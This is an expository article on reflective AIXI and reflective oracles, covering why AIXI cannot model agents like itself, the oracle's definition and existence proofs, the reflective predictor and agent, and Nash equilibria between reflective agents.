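# Reflective AIXI: agents that can model other agents as powerful as themselves

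## Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI, and the oracle that makes it possible

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to describe what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in a world it knows almost nothing about. AIXI considers every world that an ordinary computer program could simulate, and it gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. But no ordinary program can compute AIXI itself, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among those the first one considers, and no amount of observation can change that.

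In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined reflective AIXI, a variant without this limit. The agent and its environment both have access to a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device itself, and sometimes answers at random.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

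AIXI is based on Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting the next bit of an endless string of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print such strings. A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. As the bits come in, the method discards programs whose output doesn't match them and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs. If some program generates the string, it has positive weight from the start, and the predictions converge to the right ones.

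AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each time step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The hypotheses are now programs that read actions and print percepts. With m as the last step of the agent's life, AIXI chooses

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the symbol in brackets after each "max" or Σ is the variable it runs over, and q runs over the programs that print exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ when they read the actions a₁…aₘ. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that agree with the past and with one imagined future. AIXI multiplies this weight by the reward which that future would bring. It then works backwards from step m to the present, adding up over the percepts that might arrive and taking the best action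 at each step, and performs the action that comes out on top.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

Both definitions require the next output of every program under consideration. Some programs loop forever without printing anything more, and no program can determine in general which ones do.

A more direct, diagonal argument does not depend on loops. Suppose a predictor were an ordinary program that always produced its probabilities. Then a short second program could run the predictor on the string so far and print whichever bit the predictor rated less likely. This second program is a computable environment, and the predictor never does better than a coin flip in it. So a predictor that learns every computable environment cannot itself be computable. The same reasoning applies to any richer class of machines that can compute the predictor's probabilities exactly.

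For AIXI the gap is wide. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can produce a sequence of guesses at AIXI's choices that is sure to settle on the right ones. (A version that comes within any fixed ε of the best expected reward is limit-computable.)

A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program halts, does not let a predictor model environments that contain predictors like itself. The predictor could use the oracle to discard programs that loop, but an environment containing the predictor would then contain a halting oracle too, and the oracle only works for programs that don't use one. A stronger oracle could handle those environments, but a predictor that used it would again fall outside its own hypotheses. No oracle can decide halting for the machines that call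 it, because a machine could query the oracle about itself, then loop if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, also considered a weaker device, which returns the output of any machine that halts and may return either 0 or 1 for a machine that loops. This fails too, because a machine can query the device for its own output and then print the opposite bit. Such a machine always halts, so the device must return its actual output, but whichever bit the device returns is wrong.

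The difficulty arises even without learning. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, both loop forever. Even if both could predict correctly, no pair of moves would be stable, because the loser would always have switched. Classical game theory solves this by letting each player choose heads with probability one half. The reflective oracle brings the same kind of randomness into the theory of computation.

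### Where the idea came from

Fallenstein (2014) first published a version in terms of logic, in a forum post of 15 November titled *Topological truth predicates*. The post described perfect Bayesian reasoners who could use a special truth predicate to reason about one another. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, replied that few people would be able to follow it in that form. He pointed to a presentation closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor.

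Fallenstein adopted the suggestion and revised it over the following months. In the first machine-based version, the oracle always answered 0 about any machine that might fail to halt. That rule indirectly gave the oracle considerable ability to determine whether machines halt, and it made a Solomonoff-style mixture awkward to build. A later post, *Multibit reflective oracles*, replaced the rule with a definition that constrains the answer less as the chance that the machine never halts increases. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) announced the two resulting papers on 28 April. *Reflective Oracles* defines the oracle and applies it to game theory, and *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* uses it to rebuild the predictor and the agent.

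### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, that can also flip coins and put queries to an oracle O. A query consists of a machine M, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The machine M may call O while it runs. The oracle always replies with 0 or 1, and it counts as reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

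- If M, run on x with this same O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, x, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M, run on x with this same O, outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, x, p) = 0 with certainty.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or randomise between them with any probabilities. For a machine that is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, this happens only when it outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

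Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even if they repeat the same query, so the probability of answering 1 to each query describes an oracle completely. Suppose that one player in Matching Pennies picks each move with a single call to the oracle. If repeated calls always gave the same answer, the opponent could make the same call, learn the move and win every round.

Some small machines illustrate what the conditions imply. They take no input, so the notation omits x, and each contains its own source code, which is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem. Below, y denotes the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the machine's query.

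The first example is a machine M that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5), the opposite of the oracle's answer about M itself. If the oracle answers 1 with probability y, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If 1 − y were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − y must equal 0.5. The oracle is allowed to randomize at this threshold, so it can answer 0 or 1 with equal probability without contradiction.

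If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the machine outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3). By the same reasoning, its probability of outputting 1 can be neither above 0.3 nor below it. That probability must therefore be exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. The conditions on the oracle permit any bias at the threshold, but only 0.7 is consistent with this machine's behaviour.

Suppose a machine instead repeats the answer to O(M, 0.5), so that it outputs 1 with probability y, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The oracle is correct if y = 1, because the machine then always outputs 1, and also if y = 0, because the machine then never does. A fair coin works too, since it puts the machine exactly on the threshold, where the oracle may randomize. A value such as 0.8 does not work, because a probability above 0.5 requires the oracle to answer 1 every time. The definition therefore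 allows three values of y and doesn't determine which to use. There are many reflective oracles, and any theory built on them has to fix one and give it to every machine.

The oracle is less constrained when a machine may run forever. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.4. It must answer 0 only when 0.3 is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.7. From 0.4 to 0.7, it may give either answer. In effect, it can divide the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, and a predictor can use this to turn the machine's output into a proper probability distribution.

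*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the two conditions above, which would allow the oracle to answer 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.6 for the machine just described. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter "step" definition. Under this definition, each machine and input has one crossover point in the permitted range, and the oracle answers 1 for every p below it and 0 for every p above it. Its answer can be random only at the point itself.

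### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to give consistent answers about all machines at once. This is harder than finding consistent answers for one machine at a time, because each machine may query the oracle about any of the others. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such an oracle exists by treating this as a fixed-point problem.

The proof describes a candidate oracle by two functions. The function "query" gives, for each machine M and threshold p, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The function "eval" gives, for each M, a candidate value for the probability that M outputs 1. A machine here includes the contents of its tapes, so whatever state M reaches after one step of computation counts as another machine with an eval value of its own. (The input x can likewise sit on the tape.)

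Given any pair (query, eval), the proof specifies which revised pairs are acceptable. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and 0 if it is less; if the two are equal, any value between 0 and 1 will do. The revised eval(M) depends only on the next step that M takes:

- If M halts with output 1 or 0, the value is 1 or 0. After any other output the value is arbitrary.
- If M takes a deterministic step, the value is the eval of the state it reaches.
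- If M flips a coin, the value is the average of the evals of the two possible states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M calls the oracle, the rule is the same as for a coin, with "query" supplying the probability.

A fixed point is a pair that is an acceptable revision of itself. Suppose one exists, and let the oracle answer with the probabilities in "query". Induction on the number of steps then shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.3, eval(M) is therefore between 0.4 and 0.7. The oracle answers 1 when the threshold in the query is below eval(M) and 0 when it is above, so both conditions in the definition hold.

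It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem requires a continuous function, but "query" jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passes p. This matters for the machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5), whose consistent value lies in the middle of the gap. Kakutani's theorem covers maps that assign a set of acceptable values to each point, and here the set at the jump is the full interval from 0 to 1, which closes the gap. Because there are infinitely many machines, the proof uses Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version from 1952, which requires a compact and convex space. A product of intervals from 0 to 1 qualifies. Each set of acceptable revisions must also be non-empty, closed and convex, and a limit of acceptable revisions must itself be acceptable. The last requirement could fail only at a jump. But if eval(M) is above p in the limit, it was already above p from some point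 in the sequence on, so the answers were already 1. If eval(M) is exactly p in the limit, every answer is acceptable.

Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller version of this proof for machines with more than two possible outputs, where the eval values for each machine must also sum to one. They also show that for any way the definition permits an oracle to treat a machine that never halts, some reflective oracle treats it that way. It follows that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them.

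### Finding one by search

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the oracle, and the 2015 proof relies on the axiom of choice. Leike and colleagues supplied a procedure for finding one.

Suppose all queries are listed in a fixed order. A k-partial oracle assigns an answer probability to only the first k queries, and each probability must be a multiple of 2^(−k), so there are finitely many k-partial oracles for each k. A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if it changes none of the old values by more than 2^(−k−1). The partial oracles thus form a tree in which each level adds one query and halves the spacing between allowed probabilities.

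A program can test a partial oracle in finite time by running each machine in the first k queries for at most k steps. If the machine calls the oracle on a query further down the list, the run ends without output. If the query is among the first k, the program uses the assigned probability but subtracts a small margin from the probability of each answer to allow for rounding. The resulting probabilities of output 1 and output 0 are therefore underestimates of the true values under any full oracle that the partial one approximates. The partial oracle passes if it satisfies the two reflective conditions with these underestimates in place of the true probabilities.

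The search starts at the top of the tree and moves at each level to an extension that passes the test, backtracking when there is none. It never runs out of branches, because a full reflective oracle exists, and rounding that oracle to the grid at every level gives an endless path of partial oracles that pass. It returns to each level only finitely often, since each level holds finitely many candidates. So the choice at each level eventually stops changing, and the values converge. As k grows, the underestimates rise to the true probabilities, so if the limit violated either condition, the violation would have appeared at some finite level.

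The proof in the 2016 paper has a small error. Its margin of 2^(−k−1) is too narrow to guarantee that the underestimates never fall from one level to the next. Wyeth and colleagues correct this by using 2^(−k). They also extend the search to step oracles and to larger sets of outputs.

So at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which is a weak kind of computability. Anyone running the search can stop at any time and read off a provisional answer, but they cannot tell from the output whether a later backtrack will overturn it. The guarantee that the search never gets stuck also still comes from the non-constructive fixed point. But the original AIXI is not even limit-computable, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the limit-computable oracle as the main reason to favour the reflective approach.

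### Why it cannot decide halting

The oracle can answer questions about the output of arbitrary machines without being as strong as a halting oracle. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 once the program halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1 for every p below 1. If the program never halts, the machine outputs nothing, the permitted range is 0 to 1, and the oracle may still answer 1, so that answer doesn't show whether the program halts.

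Leike and colleagues prove in general that no single machine can, with every reflective oracle, tell halting programs from non-halting ones with better than even odds on each. Suppose such a machine T existed, and give it the limit-computable oracle. Asking the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above one half would then determine with certainty whether any given program halts. This would make the limit-computable oracle itself computable, because one could check whether its approximations will ever again change by more than a given amount. One could then build a machine that computes, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 about the machine itself at threshold 0.5, and that outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. Nothing in this machine is random, so the oracle must predict its output with certainty, but the machine outputs the opposite. The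 machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5) caused no such contradiction because it received only one random answer, not the probability that the answer would be 1.

The theorem rules out a method that works with every reflective oracle, but particular oracles can contain more information. We can choose the answers about ordinary programs that never halt, so some reflective oracle always answers 0 about them, and we can use it to determine which ordinary programs halt. By the argument above, this oracle cannot be limit-computable, and it still cannot decide halting for machines that call it.

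## Building the predictor and the agent

Like the original, reflective Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a string, but its hypotheses are probabilistic oracle machines. Each hypothesis M takes the bits so far as its input x and outputs only the next bit. The forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* introduced this format shortly before the 2015 papers. In earlier drafts, a hypothesis printed an endless string, so the oracle had to handle questions about whole strings. Now a query about M on input x concerns the probability of the next bit given the past, which is what a predictor needs. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any finite string.

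The same format works for an agent. The agent's environment is a machine that reads the history of actions and percepts, plus any bits of the next percept it has already produced, and outputs the next bit.

### Making every machine answer

A hypothesis may run forever on some inputs, so the predictor can't simply run it. Fallenstein and colleagues replace each machine M with a machine N that always answers. N starts with the threshold p = 1/2 and repeats two steps:

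1. Ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop. On tails, raise p if the answer was 1 and lower it if the answer was 0, first by 1/4, then by 1/8 and so on, and return to step 1.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The oracle answers 1 at threshold 0.5, so the next threshold is 0.75, where it answers 0. It answers 1 at 0.625 and 0.6875, and 0 at 0.71875. The answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … are the binary digits of 0.7. Since N stops in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4 and so on, it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7. N therefore has the same output probabilities as M without running M, and it needs two rounds on average.

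A random answer from the oracle doesn't change the result here. If M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer the first query either way. The full sequence of answers is then either a 1 followed by all 0s or a 0 followed by all 1s, and both 0.1000… and 0.0111… are binary expansions of 1/2.

For a machine M that sometimes runs forever, the search settles on a point that the oracle determines within the permitted range (0.4 to 0.7 in the earlier example). This assigns the missing probability, and the resulting distribution, called the completion of M, gives each bit at least the probability that M gave it. (Under the looser 2016 definition of the oracle, the end point of the search can be random, and Leike and colleagues take its average.) Every machine that consults the oracle about M finds the same completion. The completions of all machines with a given oracle form the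 reflective class, which is the set of hypotheses that the predictor mixes.

### Mixing the hypotheses

The 2015 predictor combines the hypotheses by rejection sampling. It draws a completed machine N at random according to the prior weights, calculates the probability that N gives to the data x, and accepts N with that probability. If it rejects N, it draws again. Once it accepts a machine, it runs that machine on x and outputs the resulting bit.

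Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a machine that always outputs 1, with equal weights, and the data are 111. The sampler draws the coin half the time and accepts it with probability 1/8, so each round accepts the coin with probability 1/16 and the constant machine with probability 1/2. Among accepted machines, the coin therefore makes up 1/9 and the constant machine 8/9, as Bayes' rule requires. The next bit is 1 with probability 1/9 · 1/2 + 8/9 = 17/18.

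The same procedure works with infinitely many hypotheses. The predictor never has to add up an infinite sum, because its forecast is its probability of outputting 1, and binary search with the oracle can find that number if needed. The sampler halts with probability one because the fair coin has positive weight and gives every string some chance of acceptance. The predictor is therefore a probabilistic oracle machine that always outputs a bit, which makes it one of its own hypotheses.

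Let ξ(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to the string x, and let w be the prior weight of a hypothesis ν. Then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every x, a property called dominance. In the example, the mixture gives 111 a probability of 9/16, which is more than half of what either hypothesis gives it. If a hypothesis has weight 2^(−ℓ), the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to x exceeds the predictor's by at most ℓ bits, however long x is. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from some machine in the class.

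The hard test is the environment that defeated every computable predictor by always outputting the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. With a reflective oracle, this environment queries whether the predictor's probability of a 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. It belongs to the reflective class, so the convergence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues applies to it. If the forecast is even slightly above one half, the environment outputs 0 with certainty, and the forecast is wrong by more than 0.5. A forecast below one half leads to a certain 1 and an error that is also more than 0.5. Convergence allows only finitely many errors of that size, so from some point on the forecast must be exactly one half, and the probability that the oracle answers yes must approach one half.

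The predictor still guesses only half the bits correctly. That was a failure in the computable case, because anyone who knew the environment's program could have predicted every bit. Here the environment's output is random, so even knowing its program would not improve the forecast.

### Weights that do not sum to one

Rejection sampling only works if a program can draw machines with the right probabilities, which requires weights that it can calculate to any accuracy. Solomonoff induction often uses the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the machine's shortest description. No program can compute K in general. A search for short descriptions may always find a shorter one later, so its estimates of the weights can only rise, and there is no way to know when they are close to the true values. The weights also sum to less than one, by an unknown amount.

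Each time a sampler draws from such weights, it runs forever with a probability equal to the missing weight, and it must draw again after every rejection. If the missing weight is m and the mixture assigns probability a to the data, the sampler outputs a bit with probability a/(a + m). With m = 0.1 and a = 0.001, that is about 1%. The oracle would assign the other 99% arbitrarily, so nothing would guarantee dominance.

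Calculating the forecast directly also has a problem. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the mixture's probability of x followed by 1, divided by its probability of x. As the estimates of the weights rise, the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it is therefore unclear whether any oracle machine can sample from these ratios.

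Their solution is a machine Q that refers to its own completion, which they call ζ. Given the data x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

Σ(N) w(N) · N(xb) / ζ(x)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses N, and xb is the string x followed by b. Q has access to its own source code, so it can find ζ(x) by querying the oracle about its own forecasts on shorter strings. It never runs itself, so there is no infinite regress. The denominator is now a number that Q can calculate to any accuracy, and the fraction rises steadily as the estimates of the weights rise.

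A machine can sample from a probability distribution even if it can only approximate the probabilities from below. Q picks a random point between 0 and 1. As its estimates grow, it assigns more of that interval to one output or the other. When the point falls in an assigned part, Q stops and returns that part's output. If the point never falls in an assigned part, Q runs forever, and the oracle supplies the output instead.

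In a small case, the fair coin and the constant machine each have weight 0.4, so 0.2 is missing. Before any data, Q outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.2. The oracle may then complete the probability of a 1 to anything from 0.6 to 0.8, say 0.7. After a first bit of 1, Q divides by 0.7 and outputs another 1 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The completion can only raise this, so ζ gives the string 11 a probability of at least 0.7 · 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, which is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities for it. The denominator cancels the same way at every step, so ζ dominates every hypothesis in the class.

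Leike and colleagues had already used a completed mixture as the denominator in 2016, and the 2025 paper developed this into a full algorithm with a proof. The result isn't quite a Bayesian mixture, since the oracle assigns the leftover probability. When the weights sum to one, a program can compute how much weight its estimates are still missing, so an ordinary mixture belongs to the class.

### Choosing an action

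Reflective AIXI uses the same kind of mixture over environments. The value of an action is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and rescaling keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the oracle, a machine can calculate this value to any accuracy by planning up to a large enough step m. Rewards after m can change the result by at most their combined weight, which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

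The agent cannot always choose between two actions by calculating their values. If the values are equal, no finite accuracy reveals it, because a difference could always appear at the next decimal place. An agent that waits for one action to come out ahead may therefore wait forever. If it instead stops at some fixed accuracy, it can pick the worse action whenever the true difference is smaller than that.

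The solution is a single query. Let V(α) and V(β) be the values of two actions, and build a machine T that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If V(α) is 0.6 and V(β) is 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle answers 1 with certainty. It would do the same if V(α) exceeded V(β) by only a billionth. If the two values are equal, T's probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

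T draws a random number digit by digit and compares it with the probability above, which it calculates to more and more places. The two numbers match in every digit with probability zero, so T itself almost surely doesn't run forever because of a tie.

For more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on, making k − 1 comparisons for k actions. Fallenstein and colleagues presented the action rule in 2015 without proving that it was optimal. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved for two actions that every environment in the reflective class has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to larger sets of actions. There is also always an optimal policy that never randomises, but the oracle machines typically cannot compute it because it would have to break ties in a fixed way.

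The mixture over environments belongs to the reflective class, so the theorem applies to reflective AIXI itself. The agent is a probabilistic oracle machine, and an environment can contain copies of it. Dominance also ensures that the agent's estimate of its future reward converges to the true value under the policy it follows, but this guarantee doesn't cover actions it never tries.

### How the agent compares with AIXI

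Reflective AIXI is in one respect easier to compute than AIXI. Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank problems, including uncomputable ones, by how hard they are to compute. Ordinary programs can solve the problems at the first level. The second level contains the limit-computable problems, the third contains those that a program with a halting oracle can approximate in the limit, and the fourth requires a stronger oracle.

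Leike and Hutter identified two things that push AIXI up this hierarchy. One is the problem of ties, and the other is that some of its environments may stop producing percepts, while Hutter's original formula for an endless future was based on the assumption that the agent survives forever. They proved that AIXI defined by this formula is not limit-computable, and placed it no higher than the fourth level. A different formula, which computes values one step at a time, removes the second problem and brings AIXI down to the third level or below. A version that only has to come within ε of the best value also avoids ties, so it is limit-computable.

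Reflective AIXI avoids both problems because completed environments never stop and the query at 1/2 handles ties without detecting them. With a limit-computable oracle, the exact agent is therefore limit-computable, without needing an ε. This advantage over AIXI has been proven only for Hutter's original formula. For the step-by-step version, Leike and Hutter prove only that exact AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is also true of some limit-computable problems.

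### Learning rules that cover only some bits

The convergence theorem assumes that some machine in the class generates all the data, but a learner often needs a rule for only part of it. In a classification task, for example, the labels may follow a simple rule while the inputs come from a source that no machine could model.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at this. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a string in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the predictor's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. They chose the odd bits adversarially, based on the predictor's own forecasts. The failure arises partly because the ordinary mixture gives the two possible next bits probabilities that sum to less than one. If the predictor rescales them to sum to one at each step, it learns every computable rule that fixes some of the bits with certainty.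 It is still an open question whether the rescaled predictor also learns rules that only give probabilities.

Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the reflective predictor learns both kinds. The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. An oracle machine can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is in the reflective class and has positive weight. The same argument does not work for the ordinary predictor, because its forecasts are only limit-computable.

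The hybrid and the predictor give the same probabilities to the odd bits, so those bits don't change the ratio of their likelihoods. The hybrid gives each correct even bit probability 1. By dominance, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits therefore never falls below the hybrid's weight. If that weight is 2^(−20), for instance, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times, no matter who chooses the odd bits.

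The general theorem covers rules that only set limits on the next bit. At each point, the rule gives a computable lower and upper bound on the probability of a 1, and where it has nothing to say the bounds are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. For any source of data that respects the bounds,

2 · E[Σ(t) dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

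where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. So the total expected squared error is finite even over an endless string. The expected number of steps at which the forecast misses the interval by more than ε is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²). If K + C is 100 and ε is 0.1, that is about 3,500 steps. The bound is loose for practical purposes, and C could be large, but it holds even if no machine in the class can generate the data.

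Kusum also showed that the predictor is calibrated on every string. Roughly, when it forecasts a 1 with probability near 0.7, about 70% of the bits turn out to be 1. More exactly, each forecast in a chosen range gets a weight that tapers off towards the ends of the range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of 1s and the weighted average forecast approach each other. The proof is again by comparison. If the forecasts in some range stayed too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over the predictor, which dominance rules out.

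The taper is necessary because no predictor could be calibrated on both sides of a sharp cut at one half if the string always went against the forecast. Such a string would contain only 0s wherever the forecast was at least one half and only 1s wherever it was below.

These proofs use the fact that any hypothesis a machine can compute from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. It is not known whether the forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Dominance alone doesn't prove that they do, because two distributions can stay within a factor of two of each other on every string even when one encodes information that no program could extract from the other.

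Kusum constructed a modified predictor with this property. It stores the probabilities of all the hypotheses in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. A stored probability p appears as the forecast 1/3 + p/3, from which a program can recover p. Any endless string begins with at most one of these strings, so the change lowers the probability the predictor gives to any string by at most a factor of three. It is an open question whether the original predictor has the property, and whether every dominant predictor in the class does.

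## Several agents in one world: equilibrium and learning

Two reflective agents in the same world can each hold the true hypothesis about the other, but that alone doesn't determine how they behave. If they know the world and each other's programs, they play a Nash equilibrium from the start, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. If they have to learn about each other, they approach an equilibrium only under further conditions, which depend on whether they know the rules of the game.

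### Agents that know each other's code

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a one-shot game as a single world program that runs every agent's program, collects the actions and returns an outcome. An agent judges an action by what the world program would return if the agent output that action and the other programs stayed the same. It then chooses with one oracle query at threshold 1/2, as reflective AIXI does. If the two actions are 1 and 0, the agent's probability of taking action 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1.

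The 2015 theorem states that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. The proof is short because the two conditions are equivalent. A reflective oracle must pick the action with the higher expected payoff and may randomise only if the payoffs are equal. A Nash equilibrium puts the same constraint on each player's choice, given what the others do.

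A lopsided version of Matching Pennies shows how this determines the odds. Row gets 1 if both players show heads, 0.5 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Column gets 1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. Let r and c be the probabilities that Row and Column play heads. Row expects c from heads and 0.5 · (1 − c) from tails, so the machine in Row's query outputs 1 with probability

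(c − 0.5 · (1 − c) + 1) / 2 = 0.25 + 0.75c

Column expects 1 − r from heads and r from tails, so the machine in Column's query outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

Suppose c were above 1/3. Row's machine would then output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always answer 1 and Row would always play heads. Column's machine would then never output 1, so Column would always play tails and c would be 0, which is a contradiction. If c were below 1/3, Row would always play tails, Column would always play heads, and c would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So c must be exactly 1/3. This means the oracle randomises its answer to Column's query, which it may do only if 1 − r is exactly 1/2. Row therefore plays heads half the time, and Column plays heads a third of the time.

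Each player is indifferent between heads and tails, so neither has a reason of their own to choose these odds. Column's probability of 1/3 depends only on Row's prizes. In this theory, the odds come from the requirement that the oracle's answers be consistent.

Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We can construct such an oracle by setting its answers to the players' queries to the equilibrium probabilities and applying the fixed-point theorem to all other queries. The resulting oracle is reflective on every query because the preset answers already satisfy the reflectivity conditions.

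Games can also yield oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries whose machines call the oracle only about queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. They turn this set into a game with one main player for each query, whose probability of choosing 1 serves as the oracle's probability of answering 1. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the machine outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is the threshold p, so a best response is a correct answer. Extra players copy the main players' probabilities to supply the independent answers that the machines need, and a variant of Matching Pennies keeps the copies accurate. For the machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5), the game has three players, and in equilibrium the main player chooses 1 half the time. Any method for computing Nash equilibria can therefore compute a finite piece of a reflective oracle.

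### Which equilibrium, and why copies defect

Many games have several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the other player chooses A with probability a, the machine in a player's query outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75a. Three sets of oracle answers are consistent. The oracle can make both players always choose A, which gives them 1 each, always choose B, which gives them 0.5 each, or each choose A with probability 1/3, which gives them 1/3 each on average.

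The agents' reasoning does not favour the first outcome over the others, because each agent takes the other's behaviour as given and responds optimally. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and two perfectly rational agents with the wrong oracle will miscoordinate four times in nine.

A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the choice of oracle doesn't matter. Suppose a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth q + 0.2 · (1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.8q. With cooperation as action 1, the machine in the query outputs 1 with probability 0.4 − 0.1q. This is below 1/2 for every q, so every reflective oracle makes both players defect, and each gets 0.2.

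The calculation doesn't change if the players are exact copies. They will certainly do the same thing, and both would be better off cooperating. But when an agent evaluates cooperation, it replaces only its own output and leaves the copy's program alone. This is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about. (Agents that treat their own action as evidence of what a copy will do can cooperate, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show.)

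Leike and colleagues extended the equilibrium result to games that go on forever, with any rules that a machine with the oracle can compute. Each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, which depend on its own. The agents' programs can still contain descriptions of one another, and they always halt because they query the oracle about each other instead of running each other. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the agents would also act optimally after sequences of moves that never occur. With a limit-computable oracle, the policies are limit-computable too.

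### The grain of truth problem

Real players rarely know each other's strategies. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player's initial belief gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that the players then eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

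The forecasts converge for the same reason as in Solomonoff induction. Players who respond optimally to accurate forecasts are then close to equilibrium.

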